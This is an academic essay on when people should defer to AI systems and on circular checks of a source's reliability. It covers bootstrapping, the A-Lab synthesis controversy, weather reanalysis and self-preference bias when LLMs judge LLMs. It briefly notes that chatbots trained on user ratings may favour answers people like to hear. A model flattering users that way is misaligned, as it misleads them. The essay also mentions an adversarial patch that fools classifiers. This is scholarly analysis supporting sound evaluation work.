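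**Entrenchment** is more troubling. People raised among fanatics choose fanatics as their authorities, and preemption then requires them to set aside their own doubts. Jäger rightly points out that fanatics are not in a better position to know, so on an objective definition they were never authorities, but their followers can't tell. Lange fears that AI systems could have the same effect less visibly by shaping what people read and believe. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that students increasingly ask language models whether they have understood something. A student who disagrees with a teacher can consult another teacher or a textbook, and the school can correct the teacher. If a model keeps misleading students about one concept, teachers can't correct that concept inside the model.

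Lange's further claim that models lack signs of failure, such as hesitation or bad reasoning, is too strong, because many classifiers output a probability and language models can write out their reasoning. But a stated probability of 70% is useful only if about 70% of such outputs turn out right, and somebody has to check that. A verdict with no probability or reasoning does look the same whether it is right or wrong. *The epistemic cost of opacity* goes further, arguing that doctors who rely on a reliable but opaque system are lucky when their beliefs are true and so don't have knowledge. Even if that is correct, deferring might still be their best option.

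Lange prefers a total evidence view, with the rule that users should defer to the model by default. They should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the model's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the model plausibly did not consider. In practice this is close to preemption with four exceptions, since someone with only ordinary contrary reasons still adopts the model's verdict. The last exception is Meehl's broken-leg case, and the rule includes no way to stop people from invoking it too often. One remedy would be to record each override with its reason and check the outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, a kind of reason justifies overriding the model only if the people who invoke it are right in more than half of those disagreements.

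Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some narrow, clinically validated tools for medical imaging come close. But in a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (2026), Lange argues that patients can rationally give a chatbot's output some weight, in proportion to its demonstrated reliability, even where trusting it would be inappropriate.

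### Do people defer in the right cases?

Experiments suggest that people often defer to a model when they shouldn't and fail to defer when they should. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group graded only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Even the experts often followed a wrong suggestion on images they were qualified to read themselves.

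*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. Because the cases were written, the doctors had no private information about the patients that could justify overriding the model. Some of GPT-4's lead when working alone may reflect better prompts, which the researchers wrote. But many doctors probably saw good answers and didn't use them.

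In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own information. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated the two sources as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. AI assistance did not improve their diagnoses on average, and the team concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

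*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so teams may do worse than the AI alone more often today, unless people have become better at deferring to it.

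These results restore part of the case for preemption. A perfect reasoner would do at least as well by weighing all the evidence, but people weigh it badly, and a doctor who does so might get more diagnoses right by always adopting the model's verdict. The drawback is that nobody would catch the "broken-leg" cases, where the doctor knows a decisive fact that is missing from the model's inputs. A hospital could keep most of the benefit by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the model's output, and sending disagreements to a second reader.

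### Who can answer for an opaque model?

Science raises a problem beyond what one person should believe, because researchers depend on colleagues whose work they could not check even if they had the time. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that this dependence requires *trust* and not just reliance. Trust can be betrayed, as when a colleague invents data, whereas a rope that snaps only disappoints the climber who relied on it. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense.

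On this view, scientists may use instruments they don't understand if somebody else understands them and can answer for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI doesn't meet this condition, because nobody fully understands how the system works and could take full responsibility for it. One of her examples is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Nobody fully knows why the patch works, and before its discovery no engineer could have promised that the classifiers were free of such a weakness.

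Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample, since biologists rely on it although nobody can say everything it learned in training. According to Ortmann, it is enough that researchers have compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in a given context, and that the people who ran the evaluations are trustworthy. Deference on these grounds still requires trust, but in the people who tested the system rather than the people who built it.

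Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes that taking full responsibility requires full understanding. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand. Researchers can't fully examine their own thinking either, so if Koskinen's standard were right, nobody could take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters would require only that someone can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He adds that Koskinen's stronger standard would give AI companies an excuse to avoid responsibility.

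The example of the child is weaker than it seems. A parent who pays for a broken window accepts the blame for it, but that doesn't mean she can vouch for what the child says about who threw the ball, and science needs people who can vouch for claims. The example of the researcher is much better. Koskinen's answer to it is that scientific justification has to be public, even if the thinking behind it is unclear. A chemist can publish a procedure that others repeat. But testers can also publish a procedure and then answer for a specific claim, such as that a model's error rate was below 2% on fresh scans from five named hospitals.

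I therefore think Ortmann and Peters are right that science still has people to trust when a model is opaque. But Koskinen is right that something is missing, because nobody can vouch for how the model will behave outside the tested range, as the toaster patch shows. There may also be nobody to answer for value judgements hidden in the model. A hospital chooses the alert threshold and can defend it, but if training produces a network that misses more cancers in one group of patients in exchange for fewer false alarms in another, nobody chose that trade-off. Testers can discover it only if they think to compare those groups.

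### How a novice can recognise an authority

Most people who use a model haven't tested it and couldn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how novices can decide between rival experts when they can't judge the subject themselves. Novices can still learn a good deal about the speakers. For example, someone in a parked car with his eyes closed may believe a stranger's description of the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

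Goldman identifies five sources of evidence about whether to trust an expert: the arguments the expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as degrees and licences, signs of bias or self-interest, and their track record. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge. Goldman's five sources of evidence apply to models to different extents.

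**Arguments** can help a novice decide whether to trust a model when she can follow them. When she can't, Goldman suggests indirect signs, such as which expert has an answer to every objection. These signs are nearly useless for a language model because it can produce a fluent rebuttal to any objection, even a correct one. An image classifier gives no arguments, so a novice can't judge it this way.

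Agreement among sources counts as evidence only if the sources are at least partly independent. A guru's followers don't add to his credibility by repeating what he says. Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, and agreement among three chatbots might be only slightly stronger evidence than one chatbot's answer.

**Credentials** need more care. An exam for doctors tests a small sample of the skills a doctor needs, and it works because people who can answer the questions usually have the other skills too. A model can pass the same exam and fail at something any doctor finds easy. Independent testing is much better evidence, provided it covers the relevant model version and task.

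When people consult a model instead of a human expert, the relevant **interests** are those of the company that makes it. The model earns no consulting fees, but the company wants customers. Companies also often train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which can reward answers that people like to hear.

**Track records** hold up best as a reason to defer to a model. Goldman points out that novices can sometimes check a prediction they could never have made. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Patients can likewise compare a model's diagnosis with the result of a later biopsy, and anyone can track how often a weather forecast is right. But many outputs are never tested this way, and a user's own experience is then a poor substitute for a track record. Someone who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake about medieval law may know too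 little about the subject to recognize one.

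## What is wrong with checking a source by its own word?

Compiling a source's track record requires knowing the right answers, and sometimes the easiest place to get them is the source itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to check whether a man is honest by asking him. Most philosophers agree, but they disagree about what the mistake is. Some think people cannot avoid doing something very similar when they trust their own eyes.

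### Alston's argument for perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could support the claim that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. But if a woman sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody else has to look to find out whether she is right. A camera doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph or read whatever instrument analyzes it. Even a science of ecology advanced enough to deduce where every goldfinch must be would rest on observations. Less direct arguments have the same problem. For example, people argue that perception must be reliable because it helps them predict and control events, but they have to look to find out whether a prediction came true.

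Suppose 97% of the sampled beliefs turn out to be true. The premises of the argument are reports such as "she believed there was a goldfinch outside, and there was one", and the conclusion is that perception is reliable. The argument isn't *logically* circular, because its conclusion isn't among its premises. But people can learn that the premises are true only by trusting perception, a problem Alston called **epistemic circularity**. A creature with some other way of detecting goldfinches could use the same argument without circularity. Alston called a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that same source, and he thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too.

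Alston claimed that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. An argument can do this only for someone who is justified in believing its premises. On many theories, seeming to see a goldfinch is enough to justify believing that one is there, as long as nothing counts strongly against it. She relies on her eyes in practice, without needing a justified belief about how accurate they are. The count can then justify that belief for the first time, which it could not do if she had needed the justification already.

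Alston also argued against demanding more of her. Suppose that seeming to see a goldfinch justifies her belief only together with a justified belief that such experiences are generally accurate. By the same reasoning, she would also need a justified belief that beliefs based on the two together are generally true, and so on without end. Some condition has to be enough by itself, and Alston saw no reason why the experience could not be.

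Alston conceded that the argument cannot persuade someone who really distrusts perception, because she would not accept its premises. Nor can anyone defend every premise with an argument, and then every premise of that argument. The claim that perception is reliable soon appears among the premises, which makes the defence logically circular. Alston compared this to tying down a belief with a rope. We can tie down any belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use to do it.

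In 1993 Alston was less satisfied with using a source's own record to support it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he wrote that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread". If perception is reliable, its record can show that it is, but the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball, and people want to know which to trust. Even if Alston is right about justification, his argument doesn't provide legitimacy in the sense used here, which requires grounds that people who don't already trust the source can examine and challenge.

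### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel turned this kind of reasoning into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. His character Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no evidence that it does and no other information about how much fuel is in the tank. When she sees that the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She combines this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

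Every step seems to satisfy reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and the gauge is reliable by stipulation. Deduction and induction are reliable too. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, Roxanne ends up with a justified belief that her gauge works, although she has never checked it. Vogel called this procedure **bootstrapping** and took it to refute any theory that allows it.

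Likelihood ratios show why she has learned nothing. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the gauge is sound, and always right, or broken, and showing one of five readings at random. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, adds that her brother may drive the car or partly fill the tank each day, so that no pattern in the readings can give a broken gauge away. Each day she compares the reading with her belief about the tank, which she copied from the reading. The two will match whether the gauge is sound or broken:

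$$\frac{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{ten matches} \mid \text{broken})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

The probability that the gauge is sound stays at 50% after ten days, and it would stay there after ten thousand. If she measured the fuel with a dipstick instead, a broken gauge would have a one-in-five chance of matching the dipstick each day, and about a one-in-9.8-million chance of matching it ten days in a row. Ten matches would then favor a sound gauge with a likelihood ratio of about 9.8 million.

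Alston's argument is epistemically circular, but the comparisons his observers make can fail, unlike Roxanne's. When a second person looks for the goldfinch, she might not see one. If human eyes produced random impressions, people would constantly disagree about what was outside the window, so their agreement is some evidence against that possibility. It is no evidence against a fault that misleads everyone in the same way.

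### Cohen's principle and the problem of the criterion

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which people can learn things from a source before they know anything about its reliability. For example, some philosophers hold that a person can know something from good evidence without knowing that the evidence reliably indicates the truth. She could then use many pieces of knowledge gained this way to confirm that her evidence is reliable, much as Roxanne does. Cohen considered a principle that would prevent this: a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable.

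As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Cohen's principle is still too weak, because it doesn't say which knowledge has to come first. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together, can say that Roxanne knows nothing about her tank until she reaches her conclusion about the gauge, and that she then gains both pieces of knowledge at once. She would satisfy the principle by the same suspicious steps. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, likewise argues that the issue is epistemic priority, meaning which knowledge depends on which. To rule out bootstrapping, the principle has to require that she know the gauge is reliable before, and independently of, anything she learns from it.

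This stronger principle leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle, the **problem of the criterion**. It arises from two claims:

1. People can know that a belief from a source is true only if they first know that the source is reliable.
2. They can know that a source is reliable only if they first know that some of its outputs are true.

Roxanne can meet both demands for the gauge by using a dipstick. But she reads the dipstick with her eyes, so she must first know that her eyesight is reliable, and for that she must know that some of the things she has seen were really there. She might check them by touch or by asking other people, but touch and hearing need checking too. She has a limited number of sources, so eventually she has to go back to one whose reliability she hasn't established. If both claims are true of every source, she knows nothing.

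We must therefore either accept scepticism or allow that some sources can provide knowledge before anyone has vetted them, in which case we need another explanation of what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. James Van Cleve concluded that philosophers should tolerate bootstrapping to avoid scepticism, but others have looked for a less objectionable answer.

Reid denied that knowledge of a source's reliability must rest on knowledge of some of its outputs. He held that people know directly, by a faculty of common sense, that their faculties are reliable. The sceptic can ask how they know that common sense is reliable. Crispin Wright proposed instead that people are entitled to assume, without evidence, that faculties such as perception are reliable, because no inquiry could start otherwise. Duncan Pritchard objected that this seems to show only that the assumption is practical, not that it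 is likely to be true. The objection is serious, because a sceptic can agree that people have to trust their eyes to cross the road.

### Where does Roxanne go wrong?

Jonathan Weisberg put the fault in Roxanne's final inference. Under his rule, **No Feedback**, someone may not use conclusions drawn from her evidence to support a further conclusion more strongly than the original evidence could. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* illustrates the rule with ravens. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens may infer that the next one will be black. But she may not add that unseen raven to her evidence, infer the colour of the following one with more confidence from 101 black ravens, and keep repeating the process. Roxanne similarly treats her inferences about the tank as new observations.

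Weisberg's rule also covers a case that Cohen's principle misses. Charlie knows from the start that his gauge is reliable, so he is entitled to believe its readings, but he then uses them to "confirm" that it is *super*-reliable. He meets even a strict requirement to know first that the source is reliable.

*Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp 2013) calls Weisberg's blanket rejection of such reasoning unwarranted and unwelcome, and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough. It draws on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, where "bootstrapping" has a more respectable meaning. Clark Glymour held in 1980 that evidence can confirm a hypothesis relative to a background theory, and that scientists may even use the hypothesis itself to interpret the data used to test it.

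For example, the ideal gas law implies that for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant. A scientist who doesn't know the constant can measure all three quantities and use the law to calculate it. Suppose she gets 1.00, then heats the gas, measures again and gets 1.25. The two results count against the law, even though she assumed it in both calculations. Glymour required that the data could have counted against the hypothesis in a way like this. Roxanne's procedure fails this requirement, because no reading could make her conclude that the gauge was wrong.

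Stating an adequate restriction is harder than seeing why one is needed. Żytkow (1986) recounts that David Christensen found cases that fit Glymour's definition but whose "confirmation" seemed highly counterintuitive, and that Glymour had to add a condition to exclude them. Douven and Kelp's approach is attractive because it allows the case of the scientist with the gas but excludes Roxanne's.

Neither No Feedback nor a milder version of it explains why Roxanne may believe the gauge on the first morning. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that she may not, and that every later problem follows from supposing that she may. Suppose that she *is* justified in believing each reading. If she believes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly refuse to believe that the gauge is right today. She can also believe this of all ten days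 together, because small risks of error add up slowly. If a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is still 99%. And if she is justified in believing that all ten were right, she can't reasonably remain undecided about the gauge, because a broken gauge would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts.

So if Roxanne is justified in believing the readings, it is very hard to deny that she can justifiably conclude that the gauge is reliable. Barnett therefore denies that she is justified in believing the readings. On Barnett's view, people are justified in believing an external source, such as a gauge or a witness, only if they have *prior* justification for thinking it reliable. Trusting a questionable source about its own reliability is then wrong for the same reason as trusting it about anything else.

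Barnett doesn't conclude that Roxanne should ignore the gauge. She should give its readings only as much confidence as its **expected reliability**, the average of its possible levels of reliability weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. (This assumes that the source isn't biased towards one answer and that she has no other evidence about the tank.) A sound gauge is right 100% of the time and a random one 20%, so the average is

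$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 60\%.$$

When the gauge reads "full", she should be 60% confident that the tank is full. This explains both why bootstrapping is tempting and why it fails. *If* the reading is right, the chance that the gauge is sound rises to 5/6, or about 83%. If the reading is wrong, the chance is zero, since a sound gauge never errs. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

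$$0.6 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.5,$$

exactly where she began. Roxanne's mistake is to treat the 60% as certainty. That takes her from 50% to 83% on the first day, and doing it again takes her to 96% on the second.

Barnett's rule also handles Charlie's case. In Barnett's version, Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. If he is certain that each of a hundred readings is correct, he will become more than 99% sure that the barometer is perfect, because a 95% reliable one would get all hundred right only about 0.6% of the time. But he was entitled to at most 97.5% confidence in each reading, and that level of confidence gives him no reason to change his mind about the barometer.

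This seems the best diagnosis of Roxanne's case, because it identifies where she claims more than her evidence supports. The debate continues, however. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (2025) traces one defect in bootstrapping to a misuse of the principle of perfect recall, an assumption about how people's knowledge carries over from one time to the next, and offers this as only a partial explanation of the problem.

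### Can a source vouch for itself?

Roxanne's gauge measures only fuel, but a person can make claims about his own reliability. Barnett calls it *self-verification* when someone believes such a claim, and shows that it differs from bootstrapping in an important way. On an imaginary island, knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either, and asks whether he is a knight. A knight will certainly say yes, but a fool will say yes only half the time. If the man says yes,

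$$P(\text{knight} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Carol has learned a little, because he might have said no, but less than she would by asking him about somebody else. If he says that another islander is a knight, and that islander was also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, she should be 75% confident that he is right. The difference arises because fools who are wrong about themselves always claim to be knights, whereas fools who are wrong about other people sometimes call a knight a fool.

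Even this small gain depends on ruling out liars. Suppose the man could also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly, and that Carol thinks the three types equally likely. A knave will also say that he is a knight. If the man says he is a knight, the chances become 40% that he is a knight, 40% that he is a knave and 20% that he is a fool. His expected reliability is 50%, the same as before she asked. Reid was therefore right about asking a suspected liar whether he is honest, but the question can help when the worry is carelessness or guesswork.

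Descartes tried to establish the reliability of reason by reasoning. Keith DeRose defended the attempt, arguing that reason could have turned out to undermine itself, so a favourable result was worth having. Barnett replies that Descartes feared an evil demon might have made his reason systematically wrong, and that we should expect systematically wrong reason to endorse itself.

### Is the failure only one of persuasion?

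Peter Markie and James Pryor have defended a different response, that circular arguments can justify beliefs but have a bad reputation because they are useless in debate. On this view, the failure is merely *dialectical*, since people who doubt the conclusion will doubt the premises too, so the argument cannot persuade them. This fits Alston's argument for perception well. It also explains how he could say that the argument justifies its conclusion and still call it a stone instead of bread, if he meant that it provides good reasons but can't answer a sceptic.

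But Roxanne's failure is more than dialectical. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody in the story doubts the gauge. She doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she still seems unable to find out by reading it. If she were planning to drive across a desert, she would have a reason to get a dipstick even with no one to persuade.

### When a circular check is harmless

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Matthias Steup (2013) argues that circularity isn't always bad. He calls it foolish to confirm a crystal ball's reliability by consulting it, because it is so plainly unreliable, and dogmatic to consider a witness reliable only because he says he is. But he considers it benign to judge a witness's reliability by critically using a rich body of the witness's own testimony.

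Suppose a witness describes a whole afternoon, including when the train left, what the weather was like and who sat where. An honest and attentive witness would give a consistent account perhaps 90% of the time, and a careless one perhaps 30% of the time, so a consistent account favours attentiveness by a likelihood ratio of 3. A lawyer can make this inference without assuming that any of the testimony is true, because she only needs to know what the witness said. This may be why the procedure is harmless. Roxanne, by contrast, has to assume that the readings are true. The lawyer still can't rule out a liar who has rehearsed a consistent story, since he would also pass 90% of the time, and the likelihood ratio between him and the honest witness is therefore 1.

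Harmless checks differ from vicious ones most clearly in that they could have counted against the source. Titelbaum uses the term "no-lose investigation" for an inquiry that might support a claim but could never undermine it. In his example, a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his love affairs, true ones if the rumour is correct and convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard such stories either way.

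However, a check needs to do more than leave open the possibility of failure. In *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, Al the fortune teller asks his crystal ball whether it is reliable. The answer could have been no, so a ban on no-lose investigations wouldn't rule out his procedure. The check also has to be a severe test, one that an unreliable source would probably fail, and there is no reason to think that a useless crystal ball would probably answer no.

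It also matters whether the source's reliability is already in doubt. Someone who has good reason to think that a drug has distorted her colour vision is no longer justified in believing that her socks are blue. Michael Bergmann argues that looking at the socks again can't restore her justification, because the doubt applies equally to the second look. If she has no reason for doubt, she may go on trusting her eyes, and what she sees may add to her confidence in them. Roxanne falls between these cases because she has no evidence either way. Bergmann's point doesn't settle what she may believe, but under Barnett's rule she may give the readings some weight without treating them as knowledge.

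Finally, a circular check is much harder to excuse when another source is available. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes that a person's belief is justified only if the method that produced it is reliable and has passed enough tests against her other methods, whether or not she remembers those tests. Most drivers test their fuel gauges this way without thinking about it. They notice how much fuel they put in when the gauge reads "half", and whether the car ever stops when it doesn't read "empty". The first radar speed guns probably went through similar tests, with a stopwatch and a measured stretch of road. Roxanne hasn't tested her gauge against any other method, so on this view she isn't justified in believing that her tank is full, even though the gauge is reliable.

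The proposal doesn't remove circularity altogether. It likens using methods to test one another to people setting their watches by each other's, with no standard clock. If all the watches are ten minutes slow, they will agree but show the wrong time.

People can't check their basic faculties without relying on some of those same faculties. Steup argues that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory. Even someone who checks her memories against a diary has to remember what the first entry said by the time she reaches the last. People can, however, look for conflicts within and between their faculties. Goldman observed that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce a mass of inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. Neither consistency nor any other available test can rule out a systematic error like the one Descartes feared.

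Barnett thinks people may rely on their own faculties, but not on external sources, without first having reason to believe them reliable. Barnett only sketches the case for treating the two differently. Alston's practical defence offers one reason, which is that people can't stop using perception and memory and would have nothing to put in their place. This doesn't show that the faculties are reliable, and it excuses unchecked reliance only on what people can't do without. Roxanne can stop trusting her gauge until she can check it with a dipstick, and people can usually withhold trust from a particular instrument, witness or diagnostic model until they have compared some of its outputs with answers from elsewhere. They will use their eyes and memories to make the comparison, but they were already relying on those.

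## What happens when AI supplies the answers it is marked against?

Checking a model requires answers from another source, which are often slow or expensive to get. A second AI model can mark thousands of outputs in an hour. Using one is a less crude form of bootstrapping than Roxanne's, who checked her fuel gauge against its own readings, because the second model can disagree with the first. But if the two models make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

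### The laboratory that graded its own chemistry

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (*Nature*, November 2023), its builders, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

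From the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, the team picked compounds that were predicted to be stable but missing from a standard catalogue of known crystals. Machine-learning models trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target, and another model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposed a different recipe.

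X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. The pattern of peaks can help identify the crystal's structure, but two different structures can have almost the same pattern. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the calculated structures. A neural network then estimated what was in each sample, after being trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. A second program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

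Machine learning planned the A-Lab's syntheses and also interpreted the diffraction patterns used to judge whether they had succeeded. This procedure could record failures, and did so 17 times, but it could also wrongly count a failed synthesis as a success.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online soon after publication, and then worked through the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 claimed materials, two of which had needed human help. In 36 of these the target supposedly made up most of the sample, and the critics counted four kinds of fault among them:

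| Fault | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the product was the predicted ordered compound and not a known disordered one | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

At least one fault affected 35 of the 36 samples. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

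The most common fault was overlooking disorder. Two metals in a crystal can sit in a fixed, repeating arrangement, or they can share the same set of positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Disorder is very common but hard to calculate, and the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. The database can therefore list as "theoretical" a compound that is only an ordered version of a disordered one chemists have been making for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two thirds of the claimed successes.

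One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, with the tin and antimony in fixed positions. Chemists had reported a disordered version in the 1980s. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions have nearly identical X-ray patterns. The likelihood ratio between the new compound and the old one was therefore close to 1, even if the pattern fitted well.

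In another case, the X-ray data could distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. An ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen would have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern didn't have it. The spacing of the atoms matched that of an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a ratio of three to one. The team fitted a disordered structure instead and still counted the result as a success.

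Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already answered Palgrave's early objections in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder offered more data to support the syntheses and agreed that a human could do better refinements, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable human was still needed to work out what the A-Lab had made.

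*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026. The team had refined all the patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain the peaks without the target. The corrected paper counts 57 targets and 40 original successes, one fewer of each than before. The team upheld 36 of those successes and judged the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone. These 36 are not the same group as the critics' 36. "New" now means new to the lab, that is, absent from the data used to train its recipe models. Szymanski and colleagues also acknowledge that other chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

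The critics were right about the headline claim, which the correction withdraws. They were also right about method, because a good fit between a pattern and a predicted structure means little until someone has tried to fit the pattern with known materials, as the manual analysis did. The A-Lab's builders were right that their robots could often make the intended material from recipes no human had written for it, which is a useful ability for a laboratory.

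The two sides still partly disagree. The critics thought half of the fits were too poor to identify anything, and the researchers who later upheld most of the successes were the same ones who had claimed them. The corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That is reasonable for judging whether the robots produced the intended composition and basic structure, but it means the 36 upheld successes don't show that anyone has made the ordered compounds the database predicted.

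AI was not solely to blame. People chose the definition of success and intervened manually when the automated refinement fitted badly. The more basic problem was that the targets and the patterns used to recognise them came from the same calculations, which assumed ordered atoms, so agreement between them could not reveal that the assumption was wrong.

### Weather that nobody measured

Weather forecasting has a similar problem on a much larger scale, and has handled it better. AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5, a **reanalysis** (a reconstruction of past weather) produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A physics-based model makes a short forecast, a program corrects it using observations from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. The result gives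 a value for every point on a global grid, including points where nobody measured anything. Where observations are sparse, the value depends heavily on the physics-based model.

Developers usually score these AI models against years of the reanalysis that they kept out of training, so a model can earn credit for reproducing the reanalysis's own errors. Weather station observations can show how much this matters. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2024) started Pangu-Weather and the European centre's physics-based model from the same conditions, then compared their forecasts with station observations and with the centre's own analysis of the weather. The two models had comparable skill on both tests. Pangu-Weather's success was therefore not just an artefact of its training data, although its forecasts were too smooth and it predicted the strength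 of tropical cyclones poorly.

Weather stations are also an imperfect standard. Most are on land, and a thermometer in a valley doesn't measure the average temperature over a grid square many kilometres wide. But their errors have different causes from a forecasting model's, so it is still useful to check forecasts against them.

### A judge with the same blind spots

Developers often have no independent measurement to check a language model's answer against, for example when judging whether a piece of medical advice is clear and complete. They therefore have one language model judge another's answers, often against a **rubric**, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. They use the verdicts to rank models and as rewards in training.

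Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge passes 95% of the right answers, so 76 of them get through. What the passes are worth depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers the judge catches:

| | Judge catches 90% of errors | Judge catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers passed | 2 | 14 |
| Total passed | 78 | 90 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 97% | 84% |

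The judge in the right-hand column shares most of the model's blind spots. Its approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 80% to 84%. It also gives the model a higher score, 90% instead of 78%, so a developer who chose a judge by the model's score would choose the wrong one.

Adding a second judge may not help. If it also catches 30% of errors, but independently of the first, then answers that both judges pass are right 88% of the time. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 84%.

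### Do models favour their own answers?

The most obvious case of shared blind spots is a model that judges itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer questions and then judge all the answers, including their own. They used tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict, such as whether an answer avoided commas or whether code passed a test. For criteria that an answer had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

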